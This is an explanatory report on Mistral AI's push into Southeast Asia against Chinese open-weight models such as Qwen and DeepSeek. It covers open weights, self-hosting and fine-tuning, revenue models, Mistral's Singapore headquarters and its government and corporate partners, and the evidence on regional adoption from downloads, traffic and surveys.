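# Mistral's bid against Chinese open-weight models in Southeast Asia

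## What are open-weight models, and who is competing to supply them?

Mistral AI is a French company that makes large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. In November 2026 it opened its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore. Many organisations in Southeast Asia already use models from its Chinese rivals, which they can download for free. Mistral publishes models for download too. What the companies can still compete over depends on what a customer gets with a downloaded model and what it still has to find elsewhere.

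### Weights, and what "open" means

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that tells a computer how to combine them. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. After enough training, nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights file and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model.

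Makers of closed models keep the file of weights private. A customer sends text over the internet to computers that the maker runs or authorises, and gets text back. The maker can change the model, raise the price or end the service. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the maker does later.

Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, add a third category, open-source models, whose makers also release the code and the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, releases its OLMo models this way, but few of the best-known models come with so much. Many people call a model "open source" when they mean only that its weights are available. A company that has only the weights can run the model and alter it, but it can't look up which texts were used in training or rebuild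 the model from scratch. Even when a model is open, its licence determines what the company may do with it.

As Lim and Wen note, the top American models are mostly closed, while the comparable Chinese ones are mostly open-weight or open-source.

### Two ways to use an open-weight model

The first is self-hosting, in which the customer runs the model on machines it owns or controls. Its documents and questions can then stay inside its own systems, but it has to find the hardware and the people to maintain it. The hardware it needs depends heavily on the model's size. Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up a terabyte of memory, so a customer has to spread them over several specialised chips. Much smaller models fit on one chip or a laptop.

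The other way is to use a hosted service, where a provider runs the model on its own computers and the customer reaches it over the internet, much as with a closed model. But the provider need not be the company that trained the model. Anyone with the necessary computers can offer the service if the licence allows, and a customer who dislikes one provider can look for another with the same model.

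Mistral sells models that customers run themselves and access to models that it hosts. Most of its customers run the models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to its August announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). In the same announcement, Mistral offered customers of its hosted service a choice between processing in Europe and in the United States, and a premium tier with a contractual uptime guarantee. Customers can combine self-hosting with the hosted service, for instance by keeping ordinary work on their own machines and renting extra capacity when demand peaks.

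Providers of hosted services usually bill by the token, a piece of text that averages around three-quarters of a word in English. They quote prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the text a model produces than for the text it receives. Text in Thai or Burmese often breaks into more tokens than the same text in English, which makes it more expensive to process.

### How a bank might adapt one

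Suppose a bank in Indonesia wants a system that answers questions from its branch staff, such as which documents a small business needs to open an account. The bank downloads an open-weight model, which it plans to train further. This is the bank's base model, meaning an existing model that another team uses to make its own.

The base model writes decent Indonesian but hasn't been trained on the bank's manuals. So the bank may begin with continued pre-training, which is more training to predict the next piece of text, using a large amount of raw text that the bank picks, such as years of internal circulars, product terms and regulations. This changes the weights, and the model learns the bank's vocabulary and some of its facts. But it hasn't yet been trained to help a cashier, and it may continue a question with more questions because some documents do.

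Post-training deals with that. The bank's specialists write or collect example questions with good answers, and the engineers train the model on them. Some would show the model citing the rule it relies on, and others would show it passing a doubtful case to the compliance department. Post-training takes far less text than pre-training, but someone who knows the bank has to check that the text is good.

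A bank can also skip both steps and leave the weights unchanged. It builds a search tool that finds the relevant page of the manual and sends it to the model with the question. This is often the cheaper way to start, and when a rule changes, the bank can update the manual without retraining the model.

The running cost of a hosted model can be calculated from its token prices. In December 2026 Mistral listed GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A question sent with 3,000 tokens from a manual and answered in 300 tokens would cost a little over half a US cent, so ten thousand such questions a day would cost about $55. The cost rises if the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning adds to the output. Input that the service has stored from an earlier request costs only $0.14 per million tokens,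 so sending the same manual pages repeatedly is cheap.

At those prices, the model itself is probably a small part of what the bank spends. The download doesn't include the search tool, the examples, the checks or the links to the bank's other software, all of which take skilled people's time.

### The suppliers

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, while Lample and Lacroix had worked at Meta on LLaMA, an early and influential family of downloadable models. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding. 凤凰网's *法国人工智能企业Mistral AI在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制AI模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, lists later rounds of €385 million in December 2023, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making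 machines.

In its latest round, in September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion, more than in all its earlier rounds together. The company's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, gives a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leads were the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with roughly €5 billion so that large European technology companies would not have to raise their money abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, points out that manufacturers led both of the last two rounds, which suits a company whose pitch is that customers should run AI on infrastructure they control. Mensch told the Financial Times, in remarks relayed by French Tech Journal, that the money would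 give Mistral an amount of computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have".

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a family of models ranging from ones that run on a laptop to ones that need a rack of servers. That range is part of Qwen's appeal as a base model, since a team can try an idea on a small model and move to a larger one later. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but has kept some of the most powerful ones closed. It is by far the largest of the companies here, and selling models is a sideline to its main business.

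Three younger Chinese companies also matter. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when a model trained on a modest budget came close to the best American ones and unsettled stock markets. It released its V4 model in April 2026 at a promotional price far below American companies' prices. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models and aims the newest at programming and agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and unveiled Kimi K3 at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Lim and Wen report that K3 rivalled leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks, and that its launch contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares.

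AI Singapore is a national research programme launched by the government in 2017 and hosted by the National University of Singapore. It takes other developers' base models and trains them further for the region's languages, under the name SEA-LION. Ang (2026) reports in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* that the programme chose Alibaba's Qwen for its latest version. AI Singapore is therefore both a user and a supplier of open-weight models, and its choice of base model has some influence on others in Singapore.

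### How to earn money from a model that people can download

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the most obvious way to make money from it, which is to be the only one selling access, so it has to charge for something else.

Hosting is the simplest way a developer might earn money from an open-weight model, because most users don't want to run one themselves. But competitors can host the same model without having paid to train it. *China's AI competition strategy*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that Chinese developers often gain nothing directly from their overseas traffic, because the platforms that host their models take the profits. Mistral is now one of those platforms. In August 2026 it began to offer Z.ai's GLM models alongside its own, and it was selling access to GLM-5.4 on the day that model was released. Mistral can therefore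 earn money from customers who prefer a Chinese model, so its competition with Chinese models in Southeast Asia is less direct than it first appears.

According to MERICS, the Chinese companies are trying to gain market share. They design models that need little computing power, price them very low and let anyone download them, hoping that developers abroad will build on them "even if it doesn’t translate into profits right away", as MERICS analyst Wendy Chang puts it. There is good evidence that developers are taking up the models. Since late 2025, Chinese models have been downloaded more than American ones on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. It is much less clear whether profits will follow. Alibaba has the easiest path to them, since a developer who starts with a free Qwen model may end up renting machines from its cloud business, whereas companies that only make models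 have no second source of revenue.

Mistral is building a business that rents out computing capacity. In August it invited large European companies to commit to several years of capacity in advance. Howcroft and Landauro reported for Reuters that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure in Europe. This income depends on data centres and electricity, and it would continue even if Mistral's customers all preferred another company's model. The business also requires a lot of capital. Mistral is putting €1.2 billion into data centres in Sweden alone, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

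Makers of open-weight models can also earn revenue from licences that let researchers and small firms use the weights for free but require large companies to pay. According to Maddyness, a French start-up news site, Mistral's main sources of revenue include licences for business use and subscriptions to its chat assistant from companies and individuals.

A supplier can also charge for sending engineers to work with a customer, whom the industry calls forward-deployed engineers. The bank in the example needed people who could choose the model, prepare the training text, test the answers and connect the system to its other software. Competitors can copy a file of weights in an afternoon, but they need much longer to build a team that knows how a particular bank works. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, bases much of her case against the Chinese suppliers on this kind of work.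 The drawback for the supplier is that each new customer requires more staff, while a hosted model can serve another customer without extra engineers.

Mistral's revenue has grown fast. In February 2026 Mensch put its annualised run rate at more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year before. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this is the previous month's sales times twelve, so it represents roughly $33 million in one month, not $400 million taken in over the year. Maddyness gives €300 million of annual recurring revenue for September 2025, or around $350 million. If the two measures are comparable, most of the twentyfold rise came before that September, and growth was much slower over the next five months.

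Mistral aims to reach $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, and its finance chief told Reuters in September that it was on track. That would take about $83 million of recurring sales a month, two and a half times the February level. Some reports turn this into a target of a billion in revenue for the whole of 2026 (VentureBeat gives it as €1 billion), which would be much harder to reach. Mistral says that it has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and that growth is strongest in Asia and North America. None of these figures separates engineering work from licences, subscriptions or rented computers, so they don't show how much customers already pay for the hands-on help that Mistral is counting on in Singapore.

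## What has Mistral set up in Singapore?

Mistral opened its headquarters in Singapore in November 2026. By then it already had an office there and had dealt with the government for about two years. Its first work in the country had been for the defence and home affairs ministries, and several large Singaporean companies had since become partners.

### The defence ministry and its laboratory

The defence ministry approached Mistral first. Geoff Soon, Mistral's vice president of revenue for Asia-Pacific, told Ang that the ministry's message came when the company was six months old and had 20 employees. It went into the spam folder, and Mistral took notice only after a phone call. Ang dates the relationship to 2024, though counting six months from Mistral's founding in April 2023 would put the message in late 2023.

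The partnership became public in March 2025, around the time of the Singapore Defence Technology Summit, where the ministry presented several AI projects, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. It also included the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which buys and develops equipment for the armed forces, and DSO National Laboratories, the country's largest defence research organisation. They wanted to adapt Mistral's existing models and build a new one to help commanders process large amounts of data faster when planning missions, according to DefenseMirror's *Singapore’s Defence Ministry Partners with France’s Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI*.

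The new model was to be a "mixture of experts". An ordinary language model uses all its weights to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model can have very many weights but use only a fraction of them at a time, so it needs less computation to run than an ordinary model of the same size, though the whole model still has to fit in memory. It is also harder to train, because a router that keeps choosing the same few experts leaves the others with little to learn from, and engineers have to keep the load balanced across many chips.

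DSO had trained its own models for years but, unlike Mistral, hadn't yet built a mixture of experts at scale. Mistral's customer case study, *Building sovereign defense AI*, says the two teams worked in a shared development environment with Mistral's training software, which later became part of Forge, the system Mistral sells for building custom models. Some of the language data came through AI Singapore, the national programme that builds its own models on Qwen. Hai Leong Chieu, who leads DSO's research on language models, said that published research often lags behind what works in practice, and that the collaboration gave his team direct access to that practical knowledge.

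According to the case study, the finished model led its class on tests of Southeast Asian languages and was good enough for DSO's intended uses. But Mistral doesn't give the model's scores or size, or name the models it was compared with, so an outsider can't tell whether it beats a model built on Qwen. DSO's decision to start a second project with Mistral is better evidence that it was satisfied. The two are now building small reasoning models to run on autonomous systems in the field, where memory and power are limited.

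DSO is an unusual customer. It has more than 1,800 engineers and scientists, and its stated aim is to train models from scratch and run them on its own premises without depending on any outside supplier. It was therefore paying Mistral partly to learn how to work without it. A supplier can still benefit from such a customer as long as it stays ahead and there is a harder project to do next, as there was here.

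DSTA has also extended its work with Mistral since 2025. *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore, describes joint research on agents that plan and carry out tasks with digital tools, and on models that help drones navigate by combining camera images with written instructions. DSTA contributes operational data, engineers and knowledge of the armed forces' needs, while Mistral contributes research and the underlying models.

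### The home affairs ministry's technology agency

HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, develops technology for Singapore's police, civil defence force, immigration service and other agencies under the home affairs ministry. In May 2025 it signed a contract with Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral agreed to fine-tune its models for HTX, help the agency build its own model family, Phoenix, and install a platform on which HTX could run and adapt models. According to HTX (2025), Microsoft would provide the underlying infrastructure and work with the agency on one of Microsoft's own small models.

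The memorandum that HTX and Mistral signed in November 2025 extended their work well beyond text and set goals for joint research, some of them difficult. According to *HTX expands partnership with Mistral AI* (Lim, 2025), the agency hoped to get robots that understand spoken or written commands and can find their way through unfamiliar streets, software that follows a target across several video feeds, automated security reviews of computer systems, and a tool that checks architects' plans against fire safety rules.

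HTX and Mistral then signed a master agreement on 28 April 2026, the first day of a public safety trade show in Singapore. Some accounts place it in May, probably because trade publications reported it then. Mitchell (2026), in *Mistral AI deepens Singapore push with HTX & Singtel*, covered it on 4 May along with Mistral's new company partnerships. According to HTX (2026), Mistral supplies a toolkit for the agency's software developers and infrastructure for running and fine-tuning models under the agreement. The two will also look for new technology for the agency's operations, and the agreement includes training to build HTX's own skills.

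A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties hope to do, without committing either to pay for it. A master agreement normally sets general terms so that a customer can order individual projects without renegotiating them each time. The contract and the two later agreements show a growing relationship, but HTX's announcements don't give a price for any of them. HTX has also announced partnerships with Google Cloud, Adobe, Singtel and NCS.

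### Singtel, NCS and ST Engineering

In spring 2026 Mistral signed memoranda with three Singaporean companies, each of which has something that a French model developer lacks in the region.

Singtel, the country's largest telecommunications group, provides the computers through its RE:AI business, which rents out GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, to customers who want their data to stay under local control. Mistral supplies models, software for training and running them, and engineers. Pipeline's *RE:AI and Mistral AI Partner*, which reproduces the companies' announcement, lists the target industries as financial services, defence, government shared services and healthcare. Mistral also plans to offer its own computing rental service on RE:AI's machines. This is a much cheaper way to enter the market than building data centres, on which Mistral is spending heavily in Europe.

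The partners also planned a joint engineering centre where their staff would build and test systems for customers. Singtel's Singapore business was to be the first customer, trying out customer-service chatbots, assistants for the staff who run its network, and a tool for evaluating tenders. Pipeline's text describes the companies as setting up the centre, but the plan may have been less certain, because in Mistral's broader announcement that spring they only "aspire" to do so. Frontier Enterprise's *Mistral AI revs up expansion in Singapore with local partners* closely follows that announcement.

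NCS, a technology services company owned by Singtel, will handle systems integration, connecting Mistral's models to the software that clients already use. These clients are in healthcare, transport and telecommunications, where security rules are strict. Mistral's own engineers do similar work. If NCS takes on much of it, Mistral can serve more customers than its own staff could, though it would presumably have to share the revenue and might know those customers less well.

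ST Engineering, a defence and engineering group, is adding Mistral's fact-checking technology to AGIL Trust, its existing product for detecting deepfakes and misinformation. The new component plans a check in several steps and draws on a wider range of content and sources, according to FCC Singapore's *ST Engineering Expands Collaboration with Mistral AI to Enhance AGIL® Trust Capabilities*. The intended users are public security agencies, which deal with ST Engineering rather than with Mistral.

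### The headquarters and its three fields

In early 2025 Verdict, a business technology site, reported that Mistral planned to open an office in Singapore. By November 2025 Marjorie Janiewicz, the company's revenue chief, was talking about expanding it. On 20 November 2026 Mistral made the office its Asia-Pacific headquarters.

Mistral and the Economic Development Board, the government agency that courts foreign investors, call the site an "extended Science Hub". Mistral plans to hire researchers for it, and its work is tied closely to customers. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l’IA souveraine* (2026) describes a centre that will develop, train and deploy specialised models suited to the regulations and working conditions of different countries in the region, with researchers close to the people who use them. Soon told Young (2026),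 in *Mistral AI opens regional HQ in Singapore, seeks to fill 200 roles*, that Singapore is "not a sales and marketing team". He said scientists make the models and engineers build the agents that use them.

The hub has three fields: the public sector, high-tech manufacturing and robotics. They start from very different positions.

DSO and HTX, Mistral's public-sector customers in Singapore, were among its first partners anywhere in customising models, according to Le Monde Informatique, so Mistral learned some of what it now offers companies elsewhere from its work in Singapore. Ang Chee Wee, HTX's chief AI officer, expects the headquarters to make the joint work easier.

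Mistral has a robotics product as well as research partners. 凤凰网 cites Robostral Navigate, an 8-billion-parameter model that Mistral developed entirely in-house. It steers a robot through complicated surroundings using a single ordinary colour camera. Many robots use several cameras or laser scanners for this, so needing only one camera could make the hardware cheaper. For now, robotics brings Mistral new work more than new customers, because the known demand in Singapore comes mostly from the same government bodies. HTX wants robots for public safety, DSTA is working on drones, and DSO wants small models for autonomous systems.

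Of the three fields, manufacturing has the least evidence behind it. In its Singapore announcements, Mistral has not named a manufacturer that has hired it to work on a factory or a production process. ST Engineering makes physical products, but its project with Mistral is about deepfakes. But multinational manufacturers have operated in Singapore for decades, and Soon told Young that they had created a pool of talent from which Mistral could hire. The manufacturers are also potential customers, and having ASML and Samsung as shareholders gives Mistral a better introduction to the chip industry than most AI developers have.

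### How many people work there

Reports of the opening give headcounts that measure different things. Mistral had around 40 people in Singapore in May 2026, when Mensch told The Business Times that the company planned for 100 by the end of the year. The figure of 200 is for all of Asia-Pacific by 2027, with most of them in Singapore. It includes existing staff, although the headline of Young's article, about filling 200 roles, could suggest 200 new jobs.

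It is less clear how many people Mistral had when the headquarters opened. Ang writes that it plans to double its regional headcount to 200, which implies it already had about 100. According to Le Monde Informatique, 200 is more than double the current number, which implies somewhat fewer. Both counts cover the whole region, so Singapore's share is smaller if anyone works elsewhere in it. Mistral had hired quickly since May, but with six weeks of the year left it had probably not reached its target of 100 in Singapore.

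"By 2027" is vague too. If it meant the start of the year, Mistral would have to double its staff in those same six weeks. 凤凰网 reports that the company will reach more than 200 people during 2027, which is far more plausible.

Both English-language reports also quote Soon on the share of staff in forward deployment. In Ang's article he says that "over 70% of our team here is forward deployed engineers and scientists", which describes the current staff in Singapore. Young quotes him as saying "about 70 per cent forward deployment capabilities", also in the present tense, but the article's subheading applies the figure to the positions Mistral wants to fill. Both descriptions can be correct if the company plans to keep the same mix as it grows.

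The percentage can still mislead because it combines engineers and scientists, and some of the scientists may spend most of their time training models and only occasionally see customers. If 70% applied to the whole region, Mistral would have had fewer than 70 engineers and scientists there at the time of the opening, and would have about 140 once it reaches 200 staff. A team of that size could handle a few large projects at once, but even 140 people is a small team for a region with thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries. DSO alone has more than ten times as many engineers and scientists.

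Mistral intends to recruit about half of its new staff locally and half from abroad, and expects to move people between regions. Built In's job advertisement *Solution Operations Manager* describes a role in the Singapore office that involves arranging such staffing with the global headquarters. The manager would also adapt the company's standard methods to local government purchasing and rules on where data may be stored. Mistral could therefore take on more work than its local staff can handle alone, but engineers brought in from other regions are less likely to know Southeast Asia's languages and institutions.

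### Few named customers outside Singapore

All seven organisations that Mistral names in Singapore are either public bodies or companies that the state part-owns through its investment company, Temasek. The public bodies are the defence ministry, DSTA, DSO and HTX. The companies are Singtel, its subsidiary NCS, and ST Engineering. Temasek is the largest shareholder in both Singtel and ST Engineering.

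Mistral's announcements in spring and November 2026, and the press coverage of them, name no customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam or the Philippines. The nearest thing to one is the partnership with Singtel, whose data centre business was preparing sites in Johor, in Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Both are near Singapore and would be connected to it by undersea cable. TelecomTV's *Singtel’s RE:AI, Mistral AI team up for sovereign pitch* notes that the sites would let customers in several countries use Mistral's models. However, a data centre in Johor can just as easily serve a bank in Singapore.

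Singtel could also help Mistral expand beyond Singapore, as their agreement provides for projects through the group's operating companies. Including the operators in which it holds a stake, the group reaches more than 820 million mobile customers in 20 countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Singtel's RE:AI and Mistral AI agree sovereign AI cloud deal for Singapore*. Those operators include large ones in Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. If one of them adopted Mistral's models for customer service, Mistral would gain a large user almost at once, but none has announced that it will.

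Mistral's recruitment isn't strong evidence of interest in the rest of Southeast Asia either. In a JobGrid advertisement for a regional human resources manager, whose duties include opening new countries, Mistral asks for experience in "Singapore, South Korea, Australia, India, Japan...". These are only examples, but Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country among them. An Asia-Pacific headquarters can grow without selling much to its nearest neighbours, and Mistral has good reason to prioritise South Korea because Samsung is a leading investor.

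The public list is certainly incomplete. Governments like to announce partnerships, but private companies rarely issue a press release when they buy access to a model online, and anyone can download Mistral's weights without telling the company. Mistral may well have paying customers in Jakarta or Bangkok that neither side has mentioned.

Even so, Mistral's named customers are a poor test of its chances against Qwen or DeepSeek in the wider region. Singapore's security agencies have money, skilled engineers and strong reasons to care who has access to their systems. They might well have been reluctant to bring in a Chinese company's engineers at any price. A retailer in Vietnam or a mid-sized bank in Indonesia is more likely to look first at cost and how well a model handles its language, and Mistral has not yet shown publicly that it can win many customers like that.

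## How widely are Chinese open models used in Southeast Asia, and why?

Companies in Singapore use Chinese open-weight models for everyday work, and a few in Malaysia have built products on them. There seems to be no count of users for the region as a whole, and the other evidence is incomplete. Companies' statements about which models they use show real use, but they come mostly from firms that like to talk about their technology. Worldwide statistics on downloads and traffic show which models are popular but not where their users are. Surveys cover AI use by country but don't show which models people use.

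### Companies that have named their models

OCBC, a Singaporean bank and one of the largest in Southeast Asia, had about 30 internal tools running on open models in August 2025. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends, according to Asia Business Daily's *Silicon Valley on Edge*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. By November 2026 it had more than 30 such tools, Ang reports. Both counts include tools that run on non-Chinese models.

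Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, describes several of the group's AI tools without saying which model each one uses. OCBC Buddy answers employees' questions about internal policies such as parental leave, and OCBC Whisper summarises calls in real time for contact-centre staff. OCBC GPT, which helps employees with writing and research, originally ran on OpenAI's closed models, as Nurdianah Md Nur reported in *OCBC to roll out generative AI chatbot for its employees globally*.

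OCBC seems to have used Mistral's models before Chinese ones. The Edge Singapore reported that the bank's data scientists worked almost exclusively with open models, and gave Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Mixtral as examples. Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, so the bank's examples had changed completely within a year. A representative said OCBC wants to avoid being locked into one model, reviews new ones as they appear, and switches when it finds one it likes, so Chinese developers can win or lose such a customer quickly.

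NCS, a Singtel subsidiary and Mistral partner, sees demand from many clients. Its chief AI officer, Edward Chen, said in July 2026 that clients were adopting Chinese open-weight models and that even government customers were "very open" to doing so, according to Computer Weekly's *NCS* (2026). NCS has a commercial reason to praise Qwen, because it has put Qwen into its own products, including its assistant NCS GPT, and has agreed with Alibaba Cloud to sell AI to companies across the region. But it also sells platforms that run on whichever model the client picks, so it would lose little if clients preferred Mistral.

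Smaller firms mix models too. Alteredverse, a Singaporean start-up that creates virtual worlds, runs open Qwen models on its own servers while it tests a product, and may move them to Alibaba's cloud when the product goes public. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* reports that the start-up's engineers prefer Anthropic's Claude Code for writing software but choose Qwen for AI characters, because they find it gives the characters more personality than Meta's open models do. The company's head, Alvin Yap, estimates that about half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models, while the other half use only Western ones. This is one person's guess, and developers who test a model may not go on to rely on it.

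In August 2025 the Malaysian technology company Zetrix launched NurAI, a chatbot that it describes as aligned with Islamic law. A showroom in Kuala Lumpur presents it as a joint effort with DeepSeek. Earlier, in May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would adopt DeepSeek as a sovereign model, running on Huawei chips, but two days later the trade ministry said that the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. YTL AI Labs, part of a Malaysian infrastructure group, trained its own model family, Ilmu, on American chips. Its chief executive nonetheless credits the research that Chinese developers publish, an influence that a count of Chinese models in use would miss.

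Companies in Indonesia seem to make little use of any advanced model, Chinese or otherwise. Paratekno, which sells Huawei's cloud services there, told The Wire China that only ten of its 60 to 80 clients had shown interest in AI models. An employee of a large Chinese technology company suggested that its AI efforts in Indonesia had had little effect. Damar Juniarto, who founded an AI research institute, worked with students at ten universities and found that they mainly used ChatGPT and that none used Qwen or DeepSeek daily.

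The Wire China names no users in Thailand, Vietnam or the Philippines. Alibaba Cloud announced an expansion in Thailand and the Philippines in 2025, which suggests it expects customers there, though they may use its servers for work unrelated to Qwen.

### What downloads and traffic can show

The best-known statistic comes from the model library Hugging Face (2026), which reported in March 2026 that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of only about 1,500 leading language models, starting in November 2023. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American models 723 million and the European models 163 million. China therefore accounted for 56% of these downloads and Europe, where Mistral is the main developer, for 8%.

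Mistral's position looks worse when measured by which models developers build on. Of the new adapted versions that people uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024, 58% started from a European model. By February 2026, only 4% did, while 70% started from a Chinese one, nearly always Qwen. These uploads reflect real use more closely than downloads do, because someone has put work into each one.

These figures sort downloads by the country of the model's maker, not the downloader's location, so they don't show how widely Chinese models are used in Southeast Asia. Hugging Face adds that models tend to get the most use in the region where they were developed, so users in China may account for a large part of the Chinese total. The Chinese share in Southeast Asia could be well above or below 41%.

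Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, including automated ones. If a bank downloads a Qwen model once and runs it on its own servers for 30,000 employees to use every day, that counts as one download. A programmer whose test software fetches a tiny Qwen model every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if no one reads the output. Cloud companies also keep copies of popular models, so thousands of their customers can use one without adding to the count.

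Even the totals depend heavily on the counting method. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. Hugging Face later reported an average of 39 million a month for the first half of the year, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba’s AI strategy bears fruit with 3 billion downloads*. Google came second with 20 million, so the order at the top is more reliable than the numbers. Lambert and Brand also found that other signs of use mostly follow the same trends as downloads.

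Traffic on model marketplaces is one sign of use. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models and pay by the token. In January 2026, Chinese models accounted for 72.7% of the tokens processed by its ten most used open models, up from 2.8% about 14 months earlier. By July, Chinese models held the top five places among all models on the service, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

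The five came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Qwen is far ahead on downloads but was not among them, probably because many of its users run small versions on their own machines. OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use, or access that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Alibaba. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than most companies do.

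Self-hosted use is almost invisible from outside. OCBC's requests to Qwen never leave the bank, and Alibaba doesn't bill for them, so they don't show up in company accounts. Few companies disclose that they use Chinese models, according to Sataua (2026), in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*. Some may not know they are using one. The coding agent in Cursor, a popular American programming tool, was built partly with Moonshot's Kimi, and most people who write code with it would never notice, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. A client of a Southeast Asian software firm could easily be using a Chinese model in the same way.

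### What the country figures can show

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 63.4% of people in Singapore were using generative AI in March 2026, and lists Thailand among the countries where use was rising fastest. The estimates are based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for factors such as internet access. They cover all AI products, so they don't distinguish people using ChatGPT from people using a tool built on Qwen.

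Microsoft also estimated the share of DeepSeek's chatbot by country, and the highest figures were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). High shares were often found where phones had DeepSeek as the default chatbot, so they are little evidence of whether companies in Southeast Asia are building on DeepSeek's weights.

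Surveys of companies have a similar gap. In the summer of 2025, McKinsey, Singapore's Economic Development Board and the news site Tech in Asia surveyed more than 300 companies in six Southeast Asian countries and found that nearly half had moved beyond trials of AI. But the Economic Development Board's *AI in Southeast Asia* explains that the sample included only companies that already used AI, and the reported results don't distinguish between Chinese models and others.

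Estimates of AI adoption in Indonesia differ widely. The Business Times classed 62% of Indonesian companies in its 2026 survey as "first movers" in AI, against 36% in Singapore, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesia's AI push gains pace with firms leading Southeast Asia*. Christian Guntur Lebang, of the Jakarta think tank Lab45, told The Wire China that fewer than 10% of Indonesian technology companies were using AI. The survey partly measured willingness to invest, which may explain some of the gap, and Lebang's figure is an informal estimate.

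Z.ai's sales are a more direct clue. In the first half of 2025, the company earned more in Southeast Asia than in any other region outside China. The regional sum was small, since Z.ai took in only about $105 million worldwide in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Still, some customers in Southeast Asia were paying a Chinese developer, in addition to those who downloaded models for free.

### Why companies choose Chinese models

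Cost comes up in nearly every account. Donald MacDonald, who heads OCBC's data office, told CMOtech Asia that using a public-cloud model for a single contact-centre application would have cost the bank $3 million in fees. OCBC had 30 such applications, which would have cost $90 million in the unlikely case that the fees were the same for each. With open models on its own chips, the bank pays for hardware, electricity and staff, but a busy day at the contact centre adds little to its costs. MacDonald added that open models catch up with the big cloud companies' new releases within two to three months, and that this is good enough for the bank.

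Control over both the data and the model also matters. Foong Chee Mun, who runs YTL AI Labs, worries that the makers of closed systems will always control them. Zenobia Chan writes in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that advanced American models may arrive late or with features missing in countries that are neither adversaries nor priority markets of the United States.

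These reasons favor any open-weight model, including Mistral's, over the top American models, which are mostly closed. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Mistral have all published weights, and the Chinese developers' advantage over them has more to do with the models themselves.

The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on two widely used rankings in late 2024 and stayed ahead into 2026. Their lead in ability was much smaller than their lead in use. Lambert and Brand explain that people who can download any model tend to take the best one, so a slightly better model can attract most of the users. A developer can therefore lose users quickly, as Mistral did after early 2024, and could win some back with a better model.

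Alibaba's many small models are another advantage. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. They can run on one ordinary graphics card, so a small firm can try them without a data centre. In February 2026 people downloaded six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models about as often as all the models from Mistral, OpenAI, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

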